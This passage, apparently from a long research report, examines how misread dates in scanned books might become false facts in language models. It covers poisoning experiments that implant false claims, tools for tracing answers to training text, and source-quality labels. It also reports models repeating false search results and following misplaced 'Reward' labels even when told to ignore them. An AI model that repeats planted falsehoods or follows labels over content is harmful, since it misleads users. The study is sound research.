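A model can stop giving a false number even when its training data repeats it. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on 100 passages based on Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires and taken some form of legal action against 183 in all. Early in training, 22 of 48 replies about the number charged gave 183. Later only 3 did, and 15 of the 22 had changed to 133. Models trained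 on neutral text also often gave 133, so the new number may not have come from the passages.

Models trained on the posts repeated the false claim of arson arrests more often than the figure 183. When asked for general accounts of the fires, they mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, and only 7 of those included the figure. In a separate test, passages that gave the correct count of 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson" still led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers.

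This makes misread digits harder to find in a model's answers. A model trained on the misread date "born 1887" might retain only that the person was born in the late nineteenth century and answer 1882. The scan would have caused the error, but searching the model's answers for 1887 would not find it.

A model that has memorized nothing about a person may still guess a year, and a few guesses will match the misreading by chance. Suppose the model has memorized 5% of the 156 misread years, or about eight, and guesses evenly among 100 years for the rest. About one or two of those guesses would also match. Nine or ten matches in total would be good evidence that the model had learned some of the misreadings, but it wouldn't show which ones.

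### From planted text to bad scans

Planted documents are fluent and numerous, and they all support the same claim. OCR errors rarely have all three properties. At least 1.57% of the scanned words in the Polish corpus described earlier are garbled, more than 1,500 times the share of the Pile that Alber and colleagues replaced. But those errors are spread over many facts and don't combine to support any one false statement.

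Removing duplicates would also eliminate repeated copies of one scanned page but leave two thousand differently worded articles. Scanning errors therefore most resemble planted text when other people have repeated them in their own words. A consistent misreading, such as "örn" for "om" in Swedish newspapers, can also be far more common than the falsehoods planted in these experiments, though a model learns a wrong word from it rather than a false fact.

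The poisoning studies therefore can't establish how many bad scans it takes for a model to state a misreading. They do show that a low overall error rate doesn't prevent a model from learning a falsehood. A collection could be 99.999% accurate and still teach a model one if the remaining errors all agreed and little other text covered the subject. To find the number for scans, researchers could add real misreadings of obscure dates to a pretraining set in 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies, with and without correct copies, and ask the trained model about each date.

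For a system that looks things up, one copy is often enough. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI systems that search for documents and write up their conclusions. None reached the false conclusions being tested when there was no misleading document to find. A single misleading document, written in the style of an authoritative paper, raised the average rate of false conclusions to 54.7%, and five raised it only to 58.3%. The researchers wrote those documents to mislead, whereas errors in a scanned page are accidental. But if the page is the only source for a date, the system will have nothing to check it against.

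## Tracing a model's statement back to its page

Proving that a bad scan caused a false answer requires tracing the answer to a passage in the training text, the passage to a scan, and the scan to the printed page. No one seems to have published such a trace for a false date. The first step has become easy for a few models whose developers release their training data. The later steps depend on whether anyone recorded where the text came from.

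### Searching trillions of words in seconds

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, built it for three of its OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data. Willison quotes Ai2's announcement that the tool also works with the later Olmo 3.

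The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every token position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving it. For a trillion tokens, this takes about log₂(10¹²), or 40, halvings. If the phrase isn't in the text, the search ends between two neighboring entries, one of which shares the longest possible opening with the phrase. One search from each token of the answer therefore finds the longest match that starts at that token.

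OLMoTrace then drops any match that lies inside a longer one and scores the rest by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens:

score = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

Here p(t) is a token's share of the training data, so long matches with rare words score lowest. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring matches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. In a test on 98 answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds. GPT-4o rated 63.3% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation.

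### What a match can't show

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo generates the statement that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool finds the same words on web pages that the user can open and judge. It would find matches for a false statement just as readily. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it.

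Dropping the shorter matches creates a problem for misread dates. Suppose the model writes "Marton was born in 1887", and one training document contains that sentence while nine others have 1837 instead. The nine match only as far as "Marton was born in", so they are dropped because that phrase lies inside the longer match. Unless some other phrase brings them up, the user will see the one document that agrees with the answer and none of the nine that contradict it. Searching the index directly for "Marton was born in" and counting how often each year follows would be better.

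OLMoTrace also has trouble with paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on passages of 7 tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. Biographical dictionaries would cause similar trouble. An entry that reads "MARTON, J., engr., b. 1887" shares almost no run of words with the sentence a model would write from it. Raw OCR text also usually keeps the printed line breaks, and a match stops at each one.

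Even when a match exists, it may not include the claim being traced. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B and found 86% of the copied tokens in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than reasoning, which would explain part of the difference. Still, an answer about Marton could contain long matches about engraving and none that includes the year.

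Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models such as GPT or Claude. The developers could, since the method works for any model if you have its full training text. Everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence, as the Queensland team did when it named Common Crawl as the likely source of "vegetative electron microscopy".

### Estimating a document's effect

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's answer would change if its training had left out a particular document. Measuring this exactly would mean training the model again for every document, so researchers use an approximation:

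influence of document d on answer a ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

The gradient g(d) describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make document d more or less likely, and g(a) does the same for the answer a. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. Roughly, if g(d) and g(a) point in the same direction, training on the document made the answer more likely. H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so the methods in use differ mainly in how they simplify it.

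Adding up many of these estimates helps answer broad questions, but finding the one document behind a single fact is harder. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers who added up such estimates to find which kinds of training text shaped a model's social reasoning.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this with small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on a full corpus and another without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as which city is a country's capital. They then took the facts that only the first model had learned and checked the ten most influential sentences for each. For a model trained on Common Corpus, a large open collection described below, at best 35% of these sentences mentioned both the city and the country, or the equivalent pair for other kinds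 of fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26%.

With one method, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the pair. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such sentences could still have affected the answer, because a model trained on many mentions of Paris may be more likely to name it as a capital. But they don't help someone looking for a misread page.

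Sindlinger and colleagues summarize earlier results that are also discouraging. In 2025, Ruis and colleagues found that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The same year, Chang and colleagues found that BM25, which only compares words, was better than influence estimates at finding text that stated a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the result of this comparison varies by benchmark. It also reports that influence estimates get worse when several documents repeat a fact or when similar documents distract from it, and both are common in scanned reference books.

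The only real check on an influence estimate is to retrain the model without the documents rated most influential. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) did this for grammar rather than facts. Removing the most influential sentences hurt the models more than removing random ones, which is good evidence that the estimates capture some real influence. The check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models were trained on no more than about 100 million words or tokens.

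For a misread year, comparing a document's influence on the two candidate years would be more informative than a single influence score. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. Someone who suspects a misreading could reverse the subtraction and look for documents that had more influence on the answer 1887 than on 1837. A keyword search could first find the documents that mention Marton, so that influence would have to be estimated for far fewer documents.

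### From a false date to the printed figure

The following trace is invented, but it uses real records. Suppose a model trained on Harvard's scanned books outputs the claim that an engraver named John Marton was born in 1887.

1. **The answer.** Ask the question in several ways, to check that the model keeps giving 1887.
2. **The passage.** Search the Harvard text for "Marton" near "1887". One book says that Marton was "born in 1887 and apprenticed in 1851", which already suggests a misreading.
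3. **The identifier.** Cargnelutti and colleagues give each volume's library barcode and store its text page by page. The barcode identifies the book, and the passage's place in the list of pages should identify the scan. This number will usually differ from the printed page number, since covers and blank leaves count too.
4. **The archive's record.** HathiTrust, a digital library that keeps a copy of Harvard's Google scans, files each volume under the same barcode with "hvd." in front. The dataset includes the link.
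5. **The scan.** Open the page image in HathiTrust's viewer.
6. **The printed figure.** If the page clearly says 1837, the OCR software misread it. If it says 1887, the mistake was the author's or the printer's. If the figure is too blurred to read, the dataset lists the barcodes of books with very similar text, and one of those may have a better scan.

If the last step gives 1837, the print was right and the transcript was wrong. That doesn't prove the model learned 1887 from this page, because other documents may give the same wrong year or the model may have guessed it. The case would be strong if the model's answer were stable and this passage were the only source found for the wrong year, but settling the question would require retraining the model on the corrected page.

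TypewriterLM would be a sensible model to try this on, because nearly all its training text comes from the public Harvard collection and its developers have already traced some of its statements to particular volumes.

### Where the trail breaks

Nobody seems to have counted how often such traces fail at each step. An outsider can't get past the first step with a closed model. With an open model, traces probably fail most often at the link between the passage and the scan.

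Suppose a family historian copies the paragraph about Marton from a scanned book onto a personal website. A web crawler collects the page, and the training set records the website's address. The address is accurate, but it doesn't lead to the barcode or the image. The best remedy is to search a digital library for the words around the date rather than the year itself, because the library's index may contain either reading.

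Cleaning a text can also cut the link between a passage and its page. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, present a new version of the Harvard collection that is easier for a program to read. They removed 433.7 million page numbers and 272.6 million running heads and footers, and regrouped the main text into paragraphs by topic, without page boundaries. A passage in this version can therefore be traced only to its book. The original text is still available, so a reader can search it page by page for the passage. Short phrases work best, because the cleaning also removed 2.3 billion hyphens to rejoin words split at the ends of lines.

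Some of the removed "page numbers" were probably data. The rule deletes short numeric lines near the top or bottom of a page, which would include a year alone on a line of a table. *The American ready reckoner*, a book of multiplication tables, lost 8.7 such lines per page. A deleted year can't mislead a model, but it may have been the correct version of a date that is wrong in another book.

The same risk exists with repeated paragraphs. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found 124 million paragraphs, about 9% of the total, that closely match at least one other. They marked nearly all of these instead of deleting them. But they also offer a simpler plain-text version that keeps only one paragraph from each group, the one whose barcode comes first alphabetically, regardless of scan quality. If one of two copies has a misread year, the wrong copy will survive about half the time.

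The marked version is very helpful for tracing an error. About 49 million of the groups contain paragraphs from more than one book, and the matching tolerates small differences such as OCR errors. Software could list every group in which the copies disagree about a year, and a person could check those pages. Some differences would be real changes between editions. Lowry-Duda and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and they say they didn't try to correct individual OCR mistakes.

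### Common Corpus and its quality tools

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection with less precise source links. It has about 2 trillion tokens under open licenses, including 886 billion from old books and newspapers. Nearly every document comes with the web address of its source, but the address may lead to a whole book or newspaper issue rather than a specific page.

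A program called OCRoscope estimates the quality of a document without a correct transcript. It first identifies the document's main language, then slides along the text seven words at a time and tries to identify the language of each short run. Damaged text confuses language detectors much more in short pieces than in long ones. The score is the share of runs that the detector assigns to the right language:

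OCRoscope score = recognized runs / all runs

On an excerpt from a 1793 issue of the *Mercure Français*, the detector failed on 41% of the runs, for a score of 59%. The French National Library's estimate for the whole document was 85%. The two figures measure different things over different stretches of text, so neither shows that the other is wrong.

A second program, OCRerrcr (the misspelling is deliberate), marks individual words that look misread. Langlais and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 documents in which people had labeled the errors. In the phrase "did not approach cer, but turned away and passed irom her presence", it marks "cer" and "irom". It is more accurate than OCRoscope, especially on lightly damaged text, but slower.

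Both programs work from the text alone, so neither is likely to detect a plausible error such as 1887 for 1837. The marks could still help a reader decide which pages to distrust.

Automatic correction of the corpus by a language model called OCRonos could also mislead someone tracing an error. Langlais and colleagues describe OCRonos as generally faithful, but it can rewrite badly damaged text, so a passage in the corpus may contain words that were in neither the page nor the original OCR.

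The second is the removal of personal data. To protect privacy without leaving gaps, Langlais and colleagues replaced phone numbers, email addresses and some other details with realistic invented ones. If a model trained on the corpus gives a wrong phone number for a business, the error may come from this deliberate replacement rather than from the scan.

### What European law requires developers to disclose

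Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used, describe private and licensed data in general terms, and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of text scraped, or fewer for small companies.

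Readers can't use these summaries to locate a page. A digital library's domain may hold millions of books, and a general description of licensed books doesn't identify any of them. The most useful entry would be the name of a public dataset. If a company listed Institutional Books, anyone could search that dataset for Marton, but they still wouldn't know which version the company used or which volumes it filtered out.

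### Repairing the source and the model

Correcting a transcript helps only future models, and only if their developers download the corrected copy. Scanned text tends to exist in several versions. Harvard's books come as original OCR, an early cleaned version and an enriched one, and Harvard's court decisions are in both the Common Pile and Common Corpus. A correction to one copy won't reach the others unless someone passes it on.

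Removing the bad page is simpler, but the results are less predictable. Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining gives some idea of what removal does, although they removed true facts rather than errors. Their model trained on Common Corpus got about 113 of 601 facts right (18.8%). When retrained without the supporting sentences, it lost 52 of those facts but gained about 30 others, a net loss of about 22 facts, or 3.7 points. The Wikipedia model lost 261 of about 660 facts and gained about 158.

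More than half of the known facts therefore survived the removal of the sentences that seemed to teach them. The filter may have missed some mentions, and a model can sometimes guess from related text, especially since the test listed possible answers. The gains were partly a side effect of the removals. Removing mentions of Warsaw, for example, made Warsaw a less likely answer to questions about other capitals, so the model could choose Prague for the Czech Republic.

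An arbitrary birth year is harder to guess from related text than a capital city, so removing the only page with 1887 should work better. But the model would then have no information about when Marton was born, and it might generate a different year. Correcting the page is better because the model could then learn 1837. Models often don't retain a fact mentioned only once, so a developer who cared about this one would also need to add the right year in several other documents.

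A model that has already learned the error is harder to fix. Its developer can fine-tune it on the correct year, but Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to implant one claim, which is impractical for one engraver. Researchers can also edit a few of a model's parameters directly, but Slocum and colleagues found that such edits didn't implant knowledge deeply, so an edited model might give the correct year when asked for it and still work out Marton's age from the old one.

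The easiest remedy is to leave the model unchanged and give it the corrected page when someone asks about Marton. This works only if the search finds the page and the model's answer follows the page rather than what the model learned in training.

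## Training with source labels and warnings

Developers can't correct every poor transcript, but they could label the poor ones and hope that the model learns less from them. Experiments suggest that a model can learn to rely less on one source than another if other training text shows that the first is wrong. A warning in plain words does very little without such evidence. Nobody seems to have published a test of scan-quality labels.

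### Two tags, one of them always wrong

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn on its own which label to trust. They took six facts about each of 4,000 famous people, such as nationality and occupation, and replaced the people's names with random strings. They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

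The first stage contained questions and answers about the renamed people, along with separate statements of who each person was. Each statement consisted of a tag, the made-up name and the real name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The two tags were random six-character strings. Statements with the reliable tag were always right, so if one identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz described a queen. Statements with the unreliable tag were always wrong, so one might identify abc as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. The model could predict the answers better by using the reliable statements and ignoring the others.

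The second stage contained only statements about new people, with the same two tags and no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked the model about these people and counted an answer as right if it matched the statement, whichever tag the statement had carried. The model got more answers right about people whose statements had carried the reliable tag.

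Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". The differences were larger when the researchers asked directly for a person's real name. They also grew with model size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

In a variation, neither tag was always right or always wrong. The model treated the tags alike when both were right equally often, and treated them more differently as they became more informative. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of people and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95%, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable one, even though the questions in its training text contradicted those false statements.

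*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar result with named sources. Two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different descriptions of the same chatbots, and other training text agreed with TechNews 75%, 90% or 100% of the time. For chatbots that the other text didn't cover, the model learned to give the more reliable source's answers.

Some details make these results hard to apply to misread dates. To keep the questions from giving away who someone was, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced every year before 1900 with its century, so 1837 and 1887 would have counted as the same answer. On the direct question about names, statements with a third tag the model had never encountered did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers can't explain why. The model also absorbed some false statements despite the evidence against them. In the first stage, it did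 slightly worse on people with a false statement than on people with no statement.

### Warnings that barely lowered belief

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that made false claims and warned that the claims were false. Belief in the claims, judged from the models' answers, rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% afterward. Documents without the warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings reduced belief by only 3.8 points.

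Labeling the claims as fiction, or their source as unreliable, didn't solve the problem either. Putting the negation in the sentence itself, as in "Marton was not born in 1887", worked much better.

The training formula suggests why. Suppose a document warns that the next sentence is false and continues "John Marton was born in 1887". Training lowers this quantity for the year:

loss = −log p(1887 | warning, "John Marton was born in")

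When a warning precedes the false sentence "Marton was born in 1887", the model can lower its loss on the year only by connecting Marton with 1887. It could learn to make that connection only after a warning, but training on the document doesn't favor this, because a model that ignored the warning would predict the year just as well. The connection is still there when a user later asks about Marton without a warning. If the sentence is instead "Marton was not born in 1887", the model has to predict the "not" as well, so it also learns the negation. A correction that supplies the right year should also help more than a bare warning, since it gives the model a competing date to learn.

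Warning a model after training works little better. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief in the implanted claims only slightly. When asked to find the false claim in a passage, the models usually failed unless it was among the least plausible. A model can't use common sense to tell whether someone was born in 1837 or 1887, so a misread birth year should be at least as hard to correct.

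Slocum and colleagues also used a label, but to reduce how often the model brought up the false claim in answers to unrelated questions. They put a short marker at the start of each false document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Together, these steps made the model less likely to mention the claim unprompted, but belief remained high when the subject came up.

### Why the tags worked better than the warnings

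The two results are compatible because only the tags helped the model predict the rest of its training data. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, a model that relied on the unreliable tag made worse predictions about a thousand people. The warnings in *Negation Neglect* are clear to a human reader, but the documents apparently contained nothing that a model would predict less accurately if it ignored the warnings.

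*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the model's behavior in the tag experiments as a kind of inference. One part of the training text contains answers that would make sense if a certain source were reliable, so the model gives more weight to that source's claims elsewhere. On this view, warnings might work if the model first trained on many documents marked as false, along with other text showing that their claims were false.

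Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the tags with each other and found a small gap, while Mayne and colleagues measured the total rise in belief. A label that reduced learning by a few percent could produce both results.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the changes that different pieces of text would make to the model. As in the earlier discussion of influence functions, let g(s) be the gradient for a statement and g(q) the gradient for a question and its answer. Their similarity is:

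similarity = g(s) · g(q) / (‖g(s)‖ ‖g(q)‖)

A higher value means that learning the statement also moves the model toward the right answer. After the first stage, this value was higher for new statements with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag, even though the model had not yet trained on either. The cause of this alignment is still unclear. The effect weakened when the model processed more examples in each training step and nearly disappeared when it processed all of them at once, but the model's accuracy on everything also fell.

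To check whether the model still had access to a person's tag when answering, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. The classifier failed when the tag stood at the start of the statement. The tag had affected how much the model learned but apparently left no usable record in it. A model trained this way on labeled scans might learn less from a bad page and still be unable to flag for users a date that came from one.

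However, the classifier succeeded when the tag stood between the made-up name and the real one. A warning about a doubtful date may therefore work better next to the date than at the top of the document, though nobody has shown that this helps with real text.

Even negation within a statement had a limited effect in this model. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. The model learned the names better from the "is" statements but showed no such difference on questions about attributes such as the country where someone had lived.

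### Web addresses as labels

Developers have begun to put labels in pretraining text, mostly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The model used the label to predict the text but was not trained to predict the label itself. The researchers left the labels out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

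A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7 with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

The labels only had to show which documents belonged together, and meaningful words in the address, such as "wikipedia", were unnecessary. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the average score was again 56.7. Short descriptions of each document's topic, written by another model, gave 56.6.

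This makes it doubtful that the gain came from trust in reputable sites, but doesn't rule it out. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were also random strings, and their model still learned which one to rely on. A model could do the same with a scrambled address if text from that site usually agreed with text from elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation. The other is that labels help the model organize its training text even if it doesn't know which groups of text are better.

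They also mention an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li that comes closer to the problem of misread birth dates. Those researchers trained models on a mix of invented biographies and unrelated text, and found that putting a special token in front of the biographies helped the models memorize them. But the token marked text worth learning, and the experiment didn't test whether another token could make a model doubt a false date.

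Labels also affect a model's answers when they appear in a prompt. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before the questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Their model got 60.9% right with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan, and 54.7% with no address. A developer who had labeled scans in training could put "good scan" before users' questions. This might steer the model toward what it learned from better transcripts, but it couldn't help with a date that appeared only in a bad transcript.

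When Gao and colleagues kept source labels on all the training text until the end of training, the model's average score without labels fell to 50.3, well below the ordinary model's. Users don't put source labels on their questions, so some of the training text has to be unlabeled too.

### Scores for quality

A scan-quality tag would resemble a quality score more than a web address. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared these two kinds of label in models with 1.5 billion parameters. A model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores gave no clear benefit, and adding them to the addresses canceled the gain. The addresses helped only when the test prompts included five worked examples. The researchers also tried Gao and colleagues' exact method but couldn't reproduce the reported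 improvement, possibly because their data and tests were different from Gao's.

Quality scores worked better in a follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), which found that the earlier scores had been too coarse. The table shows average results on nine tests after training on 100 billion tokens.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Web address | 47.7 |
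| Quality, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality, finer scale | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, unlimited descriptions | 47.3 |

The finer scale kept the first decimal place of each score, which the coarse labels rounded off. A label such as "OCR score 73" may therefore be more useful than "poor", "fair" or "good". However, the differences in the table are small, and the scores measured how educational a page was rather than its OCR quality. The collection excluded pages that scored below 3 out of 5, so the model never had to learn that a low score meant bad text.

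The same study also put the three-level score at the end of each document and had the model predict it. This raised the average to 47.1, perhaps because the model learned to detect signs of quality in the text before the score. Predicting OCR scores in the same way would mainly teach the model to detect garbled words, because most of those scores come from the text itself.

None of these averages measures whether the model gives less weight to claims from a low-scoring page. *KoCo* (2026) is somewhat more relevant. Its labels describe a document's source and its role among other kinds of knowledge, and they significantly improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Training text often contradicts such misconceptions somewhere, but it may contain nothing that contradicts a year misread in one book.

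Developers have already used labels to train at least one released model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting each training example's content type, language, domain and source before the text, so that a model might learn from the start whether the text is a book, a scientific paper or a web page. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes labels that rate quality on five levels, along with written critiques that explain the rating. A critique could in principle warn that the figures in a table are hard to read. These methods make a scan-quality label technically easy to add, although their developers had other purposes.

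### When a model follows the label instead

A model trained with reliable labels can also learn to follow the label without checking the content. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA. Each correct option had the note "Reward: 5" beside it and each wrong option "Reward: 0". When the high number was beside a wrong option instead, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time.

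An ordinary test without the notes would have missed the problem, because models trained on them still got an average of 72% to 78% of questions right. Models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" instead of "Reward" followed the misplaced label at least 99% of the time, so the word "Reward" wasn't responsible. When told to ignore the notes, one model still followed them on 97% of questions and another on all of them.

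Whether a model followed the label depended on how accurate the label had been in training. On another set of multiple-choice questions, a model followed a misplaced label 94.6% of the time if the label had always been right in training, but only 5.3% of the time if it had been right half the time. The model trained with always-correct labels could get every training answer right just by reading the label, with little need for its own knowledge.

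These labels marked answers to questions, whereas a scan label would describe a source, but the risk is still relevant to systems that retrieve documents. If a developer trains such a system on passages labeled "checked transcript" whose dates are always right, the system might repeat a misread date from any passage with that label, even if the rest of the passage made the date impossible. Including some labeled passages with known errors would reduce that risk, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues' 95% tag suggests that a few exceptions may not be enough.

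### Labels read at question time

A retrieval system can show the model a label along with the passage, so the model doesn't have to rely on a label it saw in training. This should make the warning easier to use, but the results are modest.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let models search the web and replaced the correct answers in the results with false ones. Across 14 models, an average of 68.0% of final answers repeated the false information when it was plausible, such as the name of a former German chancellor instead of the current one. The rate was 12.6% when the replacement was an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. Models would probably also repeat plausible errors in transcripts more often than obvious ones.

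The researchers then labeled the false results and told six of the models to take the labels into account:

| Label on the false search results | Answers that repeated the false information |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% |

The label "Low" reduced the rate for all six models, but by only 5.1 points on average. Without any label, an instruction to verify conflicting results with further searches did about as well, reducing the rate to 70.0% while leaving accuracy on correct results at 94.2%. An instruction to compare the results with prior knowledge reduced the rate further, to 67.6%, but accuracy on correct results fell to 90.9%. That instruction would be of little use for an obscure birth year, because the model has no prior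 knowledge of it.

Models don't treat stated reliability as a probability either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports giving two models multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor. The prompt stated how often the predictor was right, and that it otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. If it is right with probability r, Bayes' rule says that the hint should multiply the odds of the suggested option by:

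r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r)

At 25%, this equals 1, so the hint is uninformative and the model should ignore it. At 5%, it is about 0.16, so the model should move away from the suggested option. Both models still moved substantially toward that option at 25%, and even at 0%, where the hint rules it out. They also moved further toward it at 1% than at 5%.

*The SMeL Test* helps explain when labels do matter. Its documents come with web addresses and give made-up numerical facts, such as the budget of an invented government agency. In one task, the model gets only an unreliable source and should decline to answer. In another, it also gets a reliable source with a slightly different number. In a third, it writes a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable source. All the prompts warn the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often models used the unreliable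 source when it was fan fiction and the reliable source, if there was one, was the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

| Model | Fan fiction only | Two conflicting sources | Summary of two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The models could identify the better source when asked, and most used it when the two sources gave different numbers. When given only the unreliable source, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually repeated the source's number, and the other three models nearly always did. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may decline more often. Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on part of their search test, without reliability labels. All four still repeated plausible false information about half the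 time.

The documents in *The SMeL Test* differed in style as well as in their addresses, which probably made it easier to choose between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate was 24.0% on pairs of real news articles, which resembled each other more, compared with an average of 9.3% on the artificial documents. Two scans of the same book would have the same style, so a model would have to rely on the label alone.

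A search system that labels a poor scan should therefore look for a better copy too, because a model given only the labeled page is likely to repeat the date despite the label.

### What a "poor scan" tag could do

Even an accurate label of scan quality would be weak evidence about any single date. Suppose a good scan has a character error rate of 0.5% and a poor one 5%, with independent errors. All four digits of a year would be right with probability 0.995⁴, or about 98%, on the good scan and 0.95⁴, or about 81%, on the poor one, so most dates on the poor scan would still be correct. In the main experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, by contrast, every statement tagged as unreliable was false, and the effect was still small.

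The label is most valuable when two scans disagree. Let g be the chance that a year on the good scan is right and b the chance for the poor scan. If one of them is right and neither year is the likelier misreading of the other, the good scan is right with probability:

g(1 − b) / [g(1 − b) + b(1 − g)]

With the figures above, this is about 92%. Without labels, a model that saw each date once would have to treat 1837 and 1887 as equally likely, so using labels well would resolve most such conflicts.

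If the poor scan is the only source, the model's best guess should still be 1887 despite the label, but it should be about 81% confident instead of nearly certain. Getting it to express that doubt takes a different kind of training, on stated confidence.

To learn what the label means, the model would need training text in which the same facts appear in both good and poor scans, with errors more common in the poor ones. Large collections contain such text. In the enriched Harvard collection described earlier, about 49 million groups of nearly identical paragraphs include copies from more than one book. Removing all the duplicates would also remove much of the evidence about which label to trust.

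The label would have to outweigh other signs of quality. Schuster and colleagues distinguish presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, which comes from what others report about it. A badly scanned medical journal has high presumed credibility, and a "poor scan" tag would lower its reputed credibility. The tag would add little on a page full of words like "tbe", where the damage is already visible. It would add more after automatic correction, which removes the visible damage but can leave an error like 1887 in place.

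It is hard to predict whether the effect would be stronger or weaker in pretraining. Larger models responded more to the tags, but larger training batches weakened the response. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment used batches of at most about 16,000 tokens, while *Beyond URLs* used batches of about 2 million. The tags were also right next to short statements, whereas a label at the start of a scanned chapter might be thousands of words from the date. Fan and colleagues repeated each document's label whenever they split a long document, which would shorten that distance. Labeling individual pages would be better still, since a book's average score doesn't show which pages are worst.

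Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains a language model on documents labeled by scan quality and then checks its answers for misread facts. Researchers could run a small one with existing data. They could train one model with the real labels, another with the same labels shuffled among the documents, and a third with none, then ask all three about dates that differ between a good and a poor scan. If the model trained with shuffled labels answered as accurately as the one trained with real labels, the real labels would not have led the model to distrust poor scans.

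## Training a model to state how sure it is

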